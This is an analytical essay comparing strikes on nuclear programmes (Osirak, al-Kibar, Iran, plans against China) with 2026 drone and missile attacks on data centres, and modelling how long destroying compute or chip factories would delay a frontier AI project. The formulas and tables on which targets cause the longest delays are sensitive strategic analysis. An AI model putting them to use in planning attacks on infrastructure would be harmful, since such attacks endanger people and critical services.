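Iraq's nuclear scientists survived, as did the enriched uranium fuel that France had already delivered. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and didn't retaliate. Libya hoped to bomb Israel's Dimona plant in revenge, but Fuhrmann notes that even Iraq showed little interest in helping. France initially said it was willing to rebuild the reactor, but never did.

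Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, claimed that without the strike on Osirak, Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs". Critics doubt that the reactor could have supplied them. It was poorly equipped to make plutonium for weapons, and France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

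An attack can therefore change both the work a programme has left and the effort the state puts in. A programme with $W$ units of work left that completes $r$ units a year needs $W/r$ years. If an attack changes these to $W'$ and $r'$, it causes a delay only when

$$\frac{W'}{W} > \frac{r'}{r}$$

Ten times the staff and money would make up for ten times the work if Iraq had used them well. But Braut-Hegghammer describes "gross inefficiencies" in the programme, so $r$ probably rose by much less than tenfold. If she is right that Iraq had no weapons programme before 1981, $r$ was zero and the raid could only have delayed a bomb that Saddam might have decided to build later.

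The best argument for Israel's raid on Osirak is that a working reactor would have given Saddam the option of plutonium through the 1980s, and he still had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by then, which is hard to reconcile with Hymans's view that the programme had made much less progress. If Hymans is right, the raid replaced a reactor with a large programme that was going badly. Israel couldn't have known that in advance, though, and inspectors who could visit Osirak had no access to the secret programme that followed. There is no agreed estimate of how long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, and it may have sped up Iraq's progress.

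### Al-Kibar

Syria hid its reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, in a building that looked from above like a plain square block. Satellites could see the building for years, but its purpose became clear only from stolen photographs. Israel's review of its intelligence after the failure in Libya drew attention to Syria, and in March 2007 Israeli agents reportedly copied the photographs from a senior Syrian nuclear official's computer in Vienna. They showed the inside of a reactor much like the one North Korea uses to make plutonium.

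Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the building. American intelligence agencies were confident that it housed a reactor, but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they hadn't found a plant for separating plutonium. Bush had no doubt that his air force could destroy the target, but he refused. Fuhrmann quotes his explanation that bombing a country without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback".

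Israel bombed a Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007, before it started operating. Syria denied building one and bulldozed the remains. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Few leaders condemned the attack.

No evidence has emerged that Syria tried again, so this looks like the most successful strike on the list. The bombing's long-term effect is less clear, because the civil war that began in 2011 might have ended the project anyway. Without the bombing, the war might instead have left a working reactor in territory that the Islamic State group later captured.

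Iraq and Syria were unusually convenient targets. Fuhrmann points out that each depended on one main facility and that neither was about to build a bomb.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran had several important sites, one of them inside a mountain, and a large stock of enriched uranium. The attackers knew where the main plants were. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

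Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the attacks lasted until 24 June (IAEA, 2026). On 22 June, American aircraft dropped very heavy bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and American missiles hit Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar.

The strikes appear to have stopped Iran's known enrichment. In late 2025, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that Iranian officials attributed the halt to damage at Natanz and Fordow. In June 2026, Iran and the IAEA both still said enrichment had ceased, according to The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. That is a much bigger effect than anyone has shown for Stuxnet.

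The fate of the uranium that Iran had already enriched is unknown. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Ynetnews' *Iran increased stockpile of uranium enriched to near weapons-grade levels* gives the agency's benchmark of about 42 kilograms, which in theory is enough for one bomb if enriched further. The stock could therefore supply about ten bombs, and an attack that destroyed 90% of it would still leave enough for one.

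Some of this uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA first reported this on 27 February 2026, according to The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says*. The June strikes had hit the tunnel entrances, but in September 2025 Iran International reported an assessment that Iran had already restored limited access to at least one part. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) says the IAEA was concerned about activity at the site in early February 2026.

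Isfahan may also contain an enrichment plant that no inspector has ever seen. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due there the next day. The bombing started that day instead, and in November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or condition.

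Estimates of how long the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme varied widely. President Trump claimed that they had "obliterated" the programme, while a leaked preliminary assessment by the American Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. On 25 June the CIA's director said several key facilities would take years to rebuild, and on 2 July a Pentagon spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years. The disagreement is partly about what Iran would need to do. Replacing Fordow could take years, but a small undiscovered plant might be enough to finish enriching the 60% uranium.

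The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Trump has long insisted that this second war was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb, which fits awkwardly with his claim about the first. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the war also brought new strikes on nuclear facilities. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but on 18 November JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) still reported Iranian attacks on Bahrain and an American strike on an Iranian missile site.

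In October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the sites damaged in either year, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. By mid-November, Iran had gone about 17 months without any known enrichment. That is a substantial delay, but it took two wars, and part of it may be because Iran chose not to rebuild while American aircraft could return.

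The word "known" matters because the strikes also left outsiders unable to see most of the programme. The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it couldn't verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* adds that inspectors had been able to work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant since February. The American government was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that its intelligence had gaps too.

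In June 2026, Iran agreed to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of an interim deal with the United States, but the inspectors never got in. In September, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Press TV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026) reports that Iran's delegation said at the same meeting that no amount of force could destroy the country's nuclear capabilities. In November, Iran, Russia and China said full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended.

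American bombing of Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War missed many of its targets and left some nuclear sites untouched, partly because the United States didn't know they existed. Inspectors then found and dismantled most of what was left. Iraq had to let them in because it had lost the war. Bombing that drives inspectors away may achieve less than it appears to, since the attacker can destroy only the sites it knows about.

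### The planned attacks on China

In the early 1960s, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. Burr and Richelson (2001) reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test would be the worst event of the decade, and mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. Historians disagree about how close he came to wanting an attack, but his officials did study one.

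In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options against China's nuclear programme that ranged from sabotage to a tactical nuclear weapon. They warned that acting without the Soviet Union might well lead to Chinese retaliation and escalation, but thought that China could back down quickly if the Soviets cooperated. Kennedy had his envoy raise the subject in Moscow that July, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained".

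In September 1963, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, met American officials to discuss commando raids on China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. In December, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

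In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the first detailed civilian analysis of an attack on China's nuclear programme. He estimated that an attack might delay the programme by four or five years. He thought China would probably then restart it, put new facilities underground and strengthen its air defences, and might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. He also wasn't sure that American intelligence had identified all the targets.

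He was right to worry about that. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and believed that Baotou had the reactor to make it. In fact, Baotou made nuclear fuel components, and China was building its reactor elsewhere. The first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson thought was unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. That plant had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium three months before he completed his study. A Taiwanese team could conceivably have destroyed Baotou, but that alone might have done little to delay the first test.

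Johnson had also concluded in an earlier study that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power in Asia. American weapons could reach China but China's couldn't reach the United States, and he expected China's leaders to remain cautious. This conclusion probably weakened the case for an attack more than any of the military difficulties did.

But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the State Department was playing down the political consequences. After the test, George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued that Johnson had underestimated the threat, since losing two or three top cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

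On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Johnson approved their advice the same day, along with another approach to Moscow, which the Soviet ambassador rebuffed. An election was weeks away, and Johnson was anxious to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

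Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and that the officials who predicted that a nuclear China would be cautious were much more accurate than Kennedy. They have the benefit of hindsight, but Johnson reached his view before the test, with the same poor intelligence as everyone else.

Five years later, the Soviet Union considered an attack of its own. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal, and the two countries' troops had fought on their border. In August 1969, Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. Fuhrmann says the Soviet Union seriously considered a strike, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant to carry one out. China agreed to border talks that autumn, so the threat may have been a way to get them. Three things could each have held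 the Soviet Union back: the risk of Chinese nuclear retaliation, the prospect of a land war with an enormous country, and American disapproval. It is hard to tell which mattered most.

States have also held back from strikes for reasons other than fear of a wider war. In the 1980s, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann cites Indian worries about international condemnation as one reason. Pakistan was considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites in 1984, so a successful raid might have started an exchange of attacks. In 1994, the United States was prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's programme, but a diplomatic deal temporarily ended the crisis.

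### Which programmes states attack, and whether it works

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Using statistical analysis, they found that an attack was more likely if the two states had fought violent conflicts before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the target was highly autocratic.

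Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is very uncertain. Other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same numbers, but they didn't check whether the result holds under different assumptions.

More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation doesn't deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. Their study counts attacks that states seriously considered as well as those they carried out, so a government that wanted to attack but was deterred can still appear in the data as a case of interest in attacking. This may explain why the finding seems to contradict the American debate about China. The finding also covers only targets that couldn't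 retaliate with nuclear weapons of their own.

The same two researchers then compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether such attacks work. They found evidence that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often failed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. The study is more a comparison of cases than a statistical test, and each verdict depends on a guess about what the target would have done without the attack. Historians still dispute that question for Osirak.

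Fuhrmann's survey describes only four peacetime attacks: Osirak, al-Kibar, and strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998. Even if all four had caused a delay, the true success rate could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. They also aren't a random sample, because states tend to attack when they expect to succeed.

The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb. At that stage a programme may still depend on a single building, but the attacker's evidence of danger and legal case are at their weakest. By the time the danger is obvious, the programme may resemble Iran's. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly finds that strikes may halt a programme temporarily, but a state with advanced capabilities may respond by intensifying its effort or moving it underground. A government that waited for proof that a rival's AI project was dangerous could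 face the same problem, since by then the rival might have several sites and many copies of its work.

The peacetime strikes and the attacks on Iran all hit countries without nuclear weapons. The closest exception is Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Dimona, which came during a war and missed. The nearest precedent for one nuclear power openly attacking another's most important technical programme is the Soviet Union's 1969 threat, which it never carried out. The United States and China, the leading rivals in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and a strike on a data centre would leave those weapons intact.

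## Attacks on data centres in the wars of 2026

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026, which provides some direct evidence of what such attacks do. All three were already at war, and none is known to have been trying to stop an AI project. Most of the data centres ran ordinary cloud services, which rent computing and storage to customers, and none is known to have hosted a frontier training run.

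### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Early on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it too. Tom's Hardware could not establish at the time whether Iran had targeted Amazon (*Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*, 2026). The strikes came after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, which responded by attacking Gulf states that host American bases.

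AWS reported that the attacks caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and that in some cases the water used to put out fires caused further damage.

The outage was fairly limited at first. AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame explains in WTOP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that losing one data centre would matter little because others in the zone can take over its work, but losing several could leave too little capacity. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole AWS region went offline.

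On 15 September, after six and a half months, AWS gave up trying to recover some customer data. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the company couldn't restore anything held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. It gave no date for normal service to resume in either country, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

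The drones of 1 March caused only some of these losses. Cruise missiles later struck the Bahraini site, and Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

Most customers recovered by restoring backups in other AWS regions or copying out whatever data they could still reach, as AWS had urged them to do since the first days. An AI developer could save its model weights in the same way, but would have more trouble finding another region with enough of the right chips available.

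### The threat to Stargate UAE

About a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among its possible targets in the Gulf. It then threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE but, as Help Net Security notes, did not strike it.

Stargate is the Gulf site most relevant to frontier AI. The original plan was for a ten-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity, about seven times the area of Stargate Abilene in Texas. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. By September OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease, and the project is now reportedly under review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

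The attacks probably contributed to the delay of the AI project Iran had threatened, but OpenAI had announced its part in May 2025, and about nine months had already passed without a lease when the first drones arrived. In October, Iran's security chief renewed the threat, warning that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed.

### Russia strikes first and Ukraine replies

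In September, Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications sites, many of them in Kyiv. The Russian report *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (CNews, 2026) lists De Novo, New-Telco and United DC among the targets that month, followed by sites of the mobile operators Vodafone and Kyivstar. Russia's defence ministry said that Ukraine's armed forces or intelligence services used the data centres, for example to process intelligence, but CNews cites only the ministry for this claim.

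One Russian attack on Ukraine's data centres cut off the internet for 100,000 households, and others took several television channels off the air. Russia called the campaign a "forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox.'* (2026). Ukraine had limited its losses by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries.

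Ukraine's reply was faster and more concentrated, hitting five sites in eleven days. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) reports that drones struck three data centres of Yandex, Russia's leading technology company, at Sasovo on 8 October, in Kaluga on 9 October and in Vladimir on 11 October. They also struck a site of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, on 14 October, and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October.

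The purpose of the first strike was briefly unclear. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* pointed out that the Sasovo data centre stands in the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies the Russian defence industry and was under British sanctions. President Zelensky then resolved the doubt, saying in Babel's *Zelensky on the attack on the data center in Russia* that Russia kept hitting Ukrainian data centres and "we responded to them".

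### What Yandex lost

The Sasovo strike caused a large fire and interrupted many services unrelated to AI. NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company* mentions faults on the websites of Russian Railways, a property listings company and the football club Spartak Moscow. Disruption grew after the next two strikes, affecting banking, ride-hailing and Yandex's virtual assistant. Some commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings.

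Yandex had rehearsed for the loss of one of its six data centres, but lost three in four days. This is the same weakness that AWS discovered in Bahrain. Suppose each of six sites has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given week. The chance that at least three fail in the same week is then

$$\binom{6}{3} \times 0.01^3 \approx 0.00002$$

or about one in 50,000, so a sensible company wouldn't spend much to prepare for it. But failures aren't independent when someone is causing them. An attacker who can hit one site can probably hit three, and will choose the three that hurt most.

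By 11 October, Yandex was restoring search, maps, taxis and mail, but its payment service was still down, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). On 30 October, the company announced that the main functions of every service were working again, according to iXBT's *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026). Russia's digital ministry had helped Yandex find other sites for its key systems.

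Data was harder to recover than service. Yandex said on 10 November that it had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and would never recover the rest. It blamed critical damage to equipment and the affected customers' lack of backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). By 2 December, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files in its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

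Repairing the buildings will take longest. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) cites a Russian newspaper's estimate that a full repair could take up to six months, which would mean finishing as late as spring 2027.

### What happened to the AI hardware

Sasovo held two of Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company uses to train its YandexGPT model. Sanctions make their Nvidia A100 chips, the predecessor of the H100, difficult for Russia to replace. Yandex at first declined to say whether the machines had survived. Over the next two weeks, several observers assumed that the strikes had seriously damaged Russian AI, and one activist told the Associated Press that they put Russia "far behind in the AI race".

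Yandex later said that the supercomputers at two of the damaged data centres were unharmed and that it had moved them elsewhere, according to a Reuters report relayed by Ekonomichna Pravda's *Російський "Яндекс" безповоротно втратив дані 3% клієнтів після атак дронів*. If this is true, Ukraine disabled three data centres of a leading Russian AI developer without damaging the machines that train its models.

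I wouldn't rely too heavily on Yandex's account, because the company has obvious reasons to play down its losses. But it has admitted to permanent data loss, which is embarrassing enough that its account isn't pure reassurance. Firepoint, which made the drones, has the opposite incentive. IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia* reports Firepoint's claim that several modules at Kaluga were completely disabled. Moving the supercomputers must have taken them out of use for a while, so Yandex probably lost some training time even if every chip survived.

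The Sberbank strike looks more like an attack on AI, and CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) describes it that way in its headline. The unfinished building in Balakovo, with 55,000 square metres of floor space, was due to house Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that the attack on the city killed one person and that photographs suggest the drones damaged the building.

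An attack on a site that isn't running yet can only reduce what its owner will be able to do later, as a preventive attack would. But Ukraine described its strikes as retaliation for Russian ones, and a country retaliating against data centres might choose the largest one regardless of its purpose. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's biggest data centre* (2026) says Sberbank reported that its services were running normally. This would be expected if the building wasn't yet in use, and it doesn't show whether the supercomputer will be late.

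Even a long delay at Balakovo would have little effect on the global AI race, because Russian developers already trail American and Chinese ones. Sberbank estimates the gap at six to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations estimates it at three to five years.

### Comparing the attacks

| Target | Attacks | Service | Equipment and data |
|---|---|---|---|
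| Amazon, UAE | 1 March | Recovery still incomplete in mid-September | Data in one zone lost; replacement under way, no completion date |
| Amazon, Bahrain | 1 March and later | Whole region offline from April | Data held only there lost; next update due in early 2027 |
| Yandex, three sites | 8, 9 and 11 October | Main functions back by 30 October | 2.84% of cloud customers' data lost; repairs may take six months |
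| Sberbank, Balakovo | 14 October | No interruption, according to the bank | Building damaged, extent undisclosed |

Yandex restored its services in about three weeks, while AWS hadn't fully restored its Gulf services after six months. Repeated attacks on AWS may explain part of the difference, but I suspect urgency matters too. AWS could send its Gulf customers to other continents and had little reason to rush new equipment into a war zone. Yandex had to keep its services inside Russia, and the government wanted them restored. A state that considered an AI project vital would presumably behave more like Russia, so the Gulf outages may overstate how long such a project would be down.

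The attacks probably cost very little compared with the data centres they hit. Suppose a drone costs $50,000 and an attacker launches 100 of them to get a few through, spending $5 million. Under Epoch AI's cost model, an AI data centre with 100 MW of IT power costs $3.8 billion, or 760 times as much. If the chips survive, as Yandex says its supercomputers did, the attacker has at most destroyed the building and utilities, which account for about $1.2 billion of that. This is still about 240 times the cost of the attack, not counting the cost of retaliation.

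A cheap drone also has to get past air defences. Fortune quotes an analyst who says Russia has too little air defence for such a big country, and it was already struggling to protect its refineries. A government that expected an attack on one or two AI sites could surround them with defences, but it might have much more trouble protecting every site a developer could move to.

According to The Moscow Times, the facilities hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. The figure comes from an article of 12 October, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites. It also counts data centres of every kind, and those sites' share of Russian AI compute may well have been higher because much of Yandex's training hardware was there.

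Ukraine's attacks on a tenth of a country's data-centre capacity are hard to compare with an attack on a frontier AI project. A cloud company can spread its thousands of customers' work across its remaining machines. A large training run depends on its chips working together, so losing one building might stop it altogether. However, the developer could save its progress, and it would not have to keep services such as court records and train ticketing running.

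### Whether the strikes widened the wars

Iran's strikes hit property belonging to Amazon, an American company, in two countries that weren't taking part in the campaign against Iran. That widened the war, but Iran was attacking the Gulf states anyway, and there is no sign that the damage to Amazon provoked a separate response.

Russia and Ukraine added data centres to a list of targets that already included refineries, ports and online retailers' warehouses. Ukraine's retaliation didn't persuade Russia to stop. Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine* reports that the Russian defence ministry later claimed to have hit the server rooms of MKM Telecom. On 2 December, Russian drones struck a data centre in Dnipro that the ministry said was processing satellite images for the Ukrainian army.

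This was a small step for two armies that had been fighting for more than four years, so it gives little idea of how Washington or Beijing would react to the same attack in peacetime. Still, retaliation in kind led from the first Russian strikes to burning data centres on both sides within weeks.

### Where companies want to build now

Yandex is spreading its cloud over new, independent sites in several Russian regions and will make backups by default. Other Russian companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Before they can use such sites, the Russian government may have to relax its rules, which require companies to store data in Russia.

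Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters in September that the country is moving digital infrastructure underground. Officials in the UAE have hinted at doing the same, and drone defences near data centres are another option there. The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that insuring data centres in the Middle East is becoming more expensive, which might push some projects to safer countries even if there are no further attacks.

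All of this would make a second campaign harder, since small, scattered or buried sites are more difficult to find. If backup sites are abroad, the attacker may have to choose between leaving them alone and bombing a country it isn't at war with. Ukraine would face this choice if Yandex's servers were in Kazakhstan.

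## How long an attack would delay an AI project

Iran, Russia and Ukraine mostly hit ordinary cloud sites, so estimates of how long a frontier AI project would need to recover have to come from models rather than from those attacks. One researcher simulated attacks on American and Chinese compute and concluded that even extensive attacks would delay a victim determined to continue by only about one to five years.

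### A simulation of attacks on compute

The simulation tracks effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer that learns to train the same model with half the operations doubles its effective compute with the same chips. The researcher picked a level of effective compute that might be enough for superintelligence, forecast when each country would reach it, then repeated the forecast with part of the country's compute destroyed. The delay is the difference between the two dates.

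The forecast takes its growth rate for compute from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, part of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, in which the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year. China's share falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack, because the simulation assumes that the United States partly closes off China's access to chips through imports, smuggling and remote rental. The simulation also assumes that software improves faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, so destroying chips slows algorithmic progress too.

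Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute caused very little delay. Attacking the chip factories instead raised the peak delay almost tenfold, but only if the attack came early, because by the time there was good evidence of powerful models, most of the chips the victim needed were already installed. Attacking both data centres and factories didn't raise the peak much further, but it stayed effective for longer. The longest delays came from a continuing campaign that destroyed 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever came online each month. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

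These attacks would have to hit several dozen targets, many of them in a nuclear power's territory. The researcher thinks this would be extremely difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more sites to hit and less ability to reach them. China would also damage its own supply of Nvidia chips by attacking the factories that make them.

That last point may be weakening. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Epoch AI also puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%, well below the simulation's starting figure. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may explain much of the difference. Rented chips would be awkward to attack because they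 are in other countries and belong to other people.

### The arithmetic of rebuilding

A much simpler calculation, meant only as an illustration, helps to show where such results come from. Suppose an attack destroys a share $f$ of a country's compute, and what is left then grows by a factor $g$ a year. After $t$ years the country has $(1-f)g^t$ times its original stock, so it gets back to where it was after

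$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)}{\ln g}$$

years. Recent estimates of $g$ are between about 2 and 3. Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Growth has since slowed a little. A November headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over a year. New capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown.

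In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, growth has already slowed to about 2.2-fold a year and falls to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The table gives the delay in years at four growth rates.

| Share destroyed | $g$ = 3 | $g$ = 2.6 | $g$ = 2.2 | $g$ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 10.3 |
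| 99% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 20.6 |

Destroying 99% of a country's computing capacity would delay it twice as long as destroying 90%, although the last few sites are presumably the hardest to find. The growth rate of that capacity matters at least as much as the share destroyed. If the boom ends, an attack that would set a country back two or three years today could set it back ten.

The middle row roughly matches a rule of thumb in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a tenfold compute advantage is worth about one to two years. That rule compares two countries that learn from each other's advances, so it isn't an independent test of the formula.

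### Factories matter more than data centres

The formula applies the growth factor only to the chips that survive, so it assumes that a country that loses 90% of its chips also receives 90% fewer new ones. But factories can keep supplying new chips after existing ones are destroyed. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a country that lost all its chips but kept receiving new ones as planned would be back to its old total in under nine months.

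To separate the two, let $h$ be the share of future deliveries that the attack prevents, and $T$ the number of years in which the country would have had enough compute without an attack. The delay is then

$$\frac{\ln\left(1+\frac{g^T-1+f}{1-h}\right)}{\ln g} - T$$

If $h = f$, this reduces to the earlier formula. The next table gives the delay in months for $g = 2.6$. "Destroyed" always means 90% destroyed, and the last row adds continuing attacks on 90% of the few chips that still arrive.

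| Attack | Enough compute already | Enough in one year | Enough in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres destroyed | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Factories destroyed | 0 | 24 | 27 |
| Both destroyed | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Both, then most new chips | 57 | 57 | 58 |

This reproduces the simulation's main pattern with almost none of its detail. Bombing data centres delays the project by a few months at most, because the country is about to install far more compute than it loses. Attacking factories delays the project by about two years, but has no effect once the project has all the chips it needs. The delays in the table range from zero to nearly five years, so an estimate of "one to five years" mostly reflects different choices about what to attack and for how long.

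The table also assumes that nobody repairs the factories. If they were running again within two years, the longer delays would shrink. However, it also assumes that the victim's investors carry on as before. The researcher who ran the simulation doubts this, since companies and insurers would be reluctant to pay for buildings that were being bombed, and a government might have to take over the funding. A one-year halt in construction would add as much as a year to each delay.

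Destroying 90% of a country's compute may also take more than the several dozen targets in the simulation. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database covered 86 sites worldwide that held an estimated 44% of global AI compute. If an attacker destroyed all 86 and the factories kept running, the world would regain its old total in less than five months.

Software progress shortens the delay further. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year whatever happened to the chips, the 29-month delay would fall to about 13 months, because each surviving chip would soon do the work of several. That assumption is too favourable to the victim, as researchers need chips to test new algorithms. The simulation therefore ties software progress to compute, but nobody knows how tightly the two are linked, and the strength of that link could change the estimated delay by a factor of two.

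### Taking over the surviving chips

Leading developers use only part of their country's compute, and only part of that goes to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and reports that the company divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers that year. A government could therefore respond to an attack by seizing commercial chips and giving them to its best developer.

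In the simulation, the government gives the developer 90% of the surviving compute, and the developer uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might frighten the US government into a national project that it would otherwise never have started.

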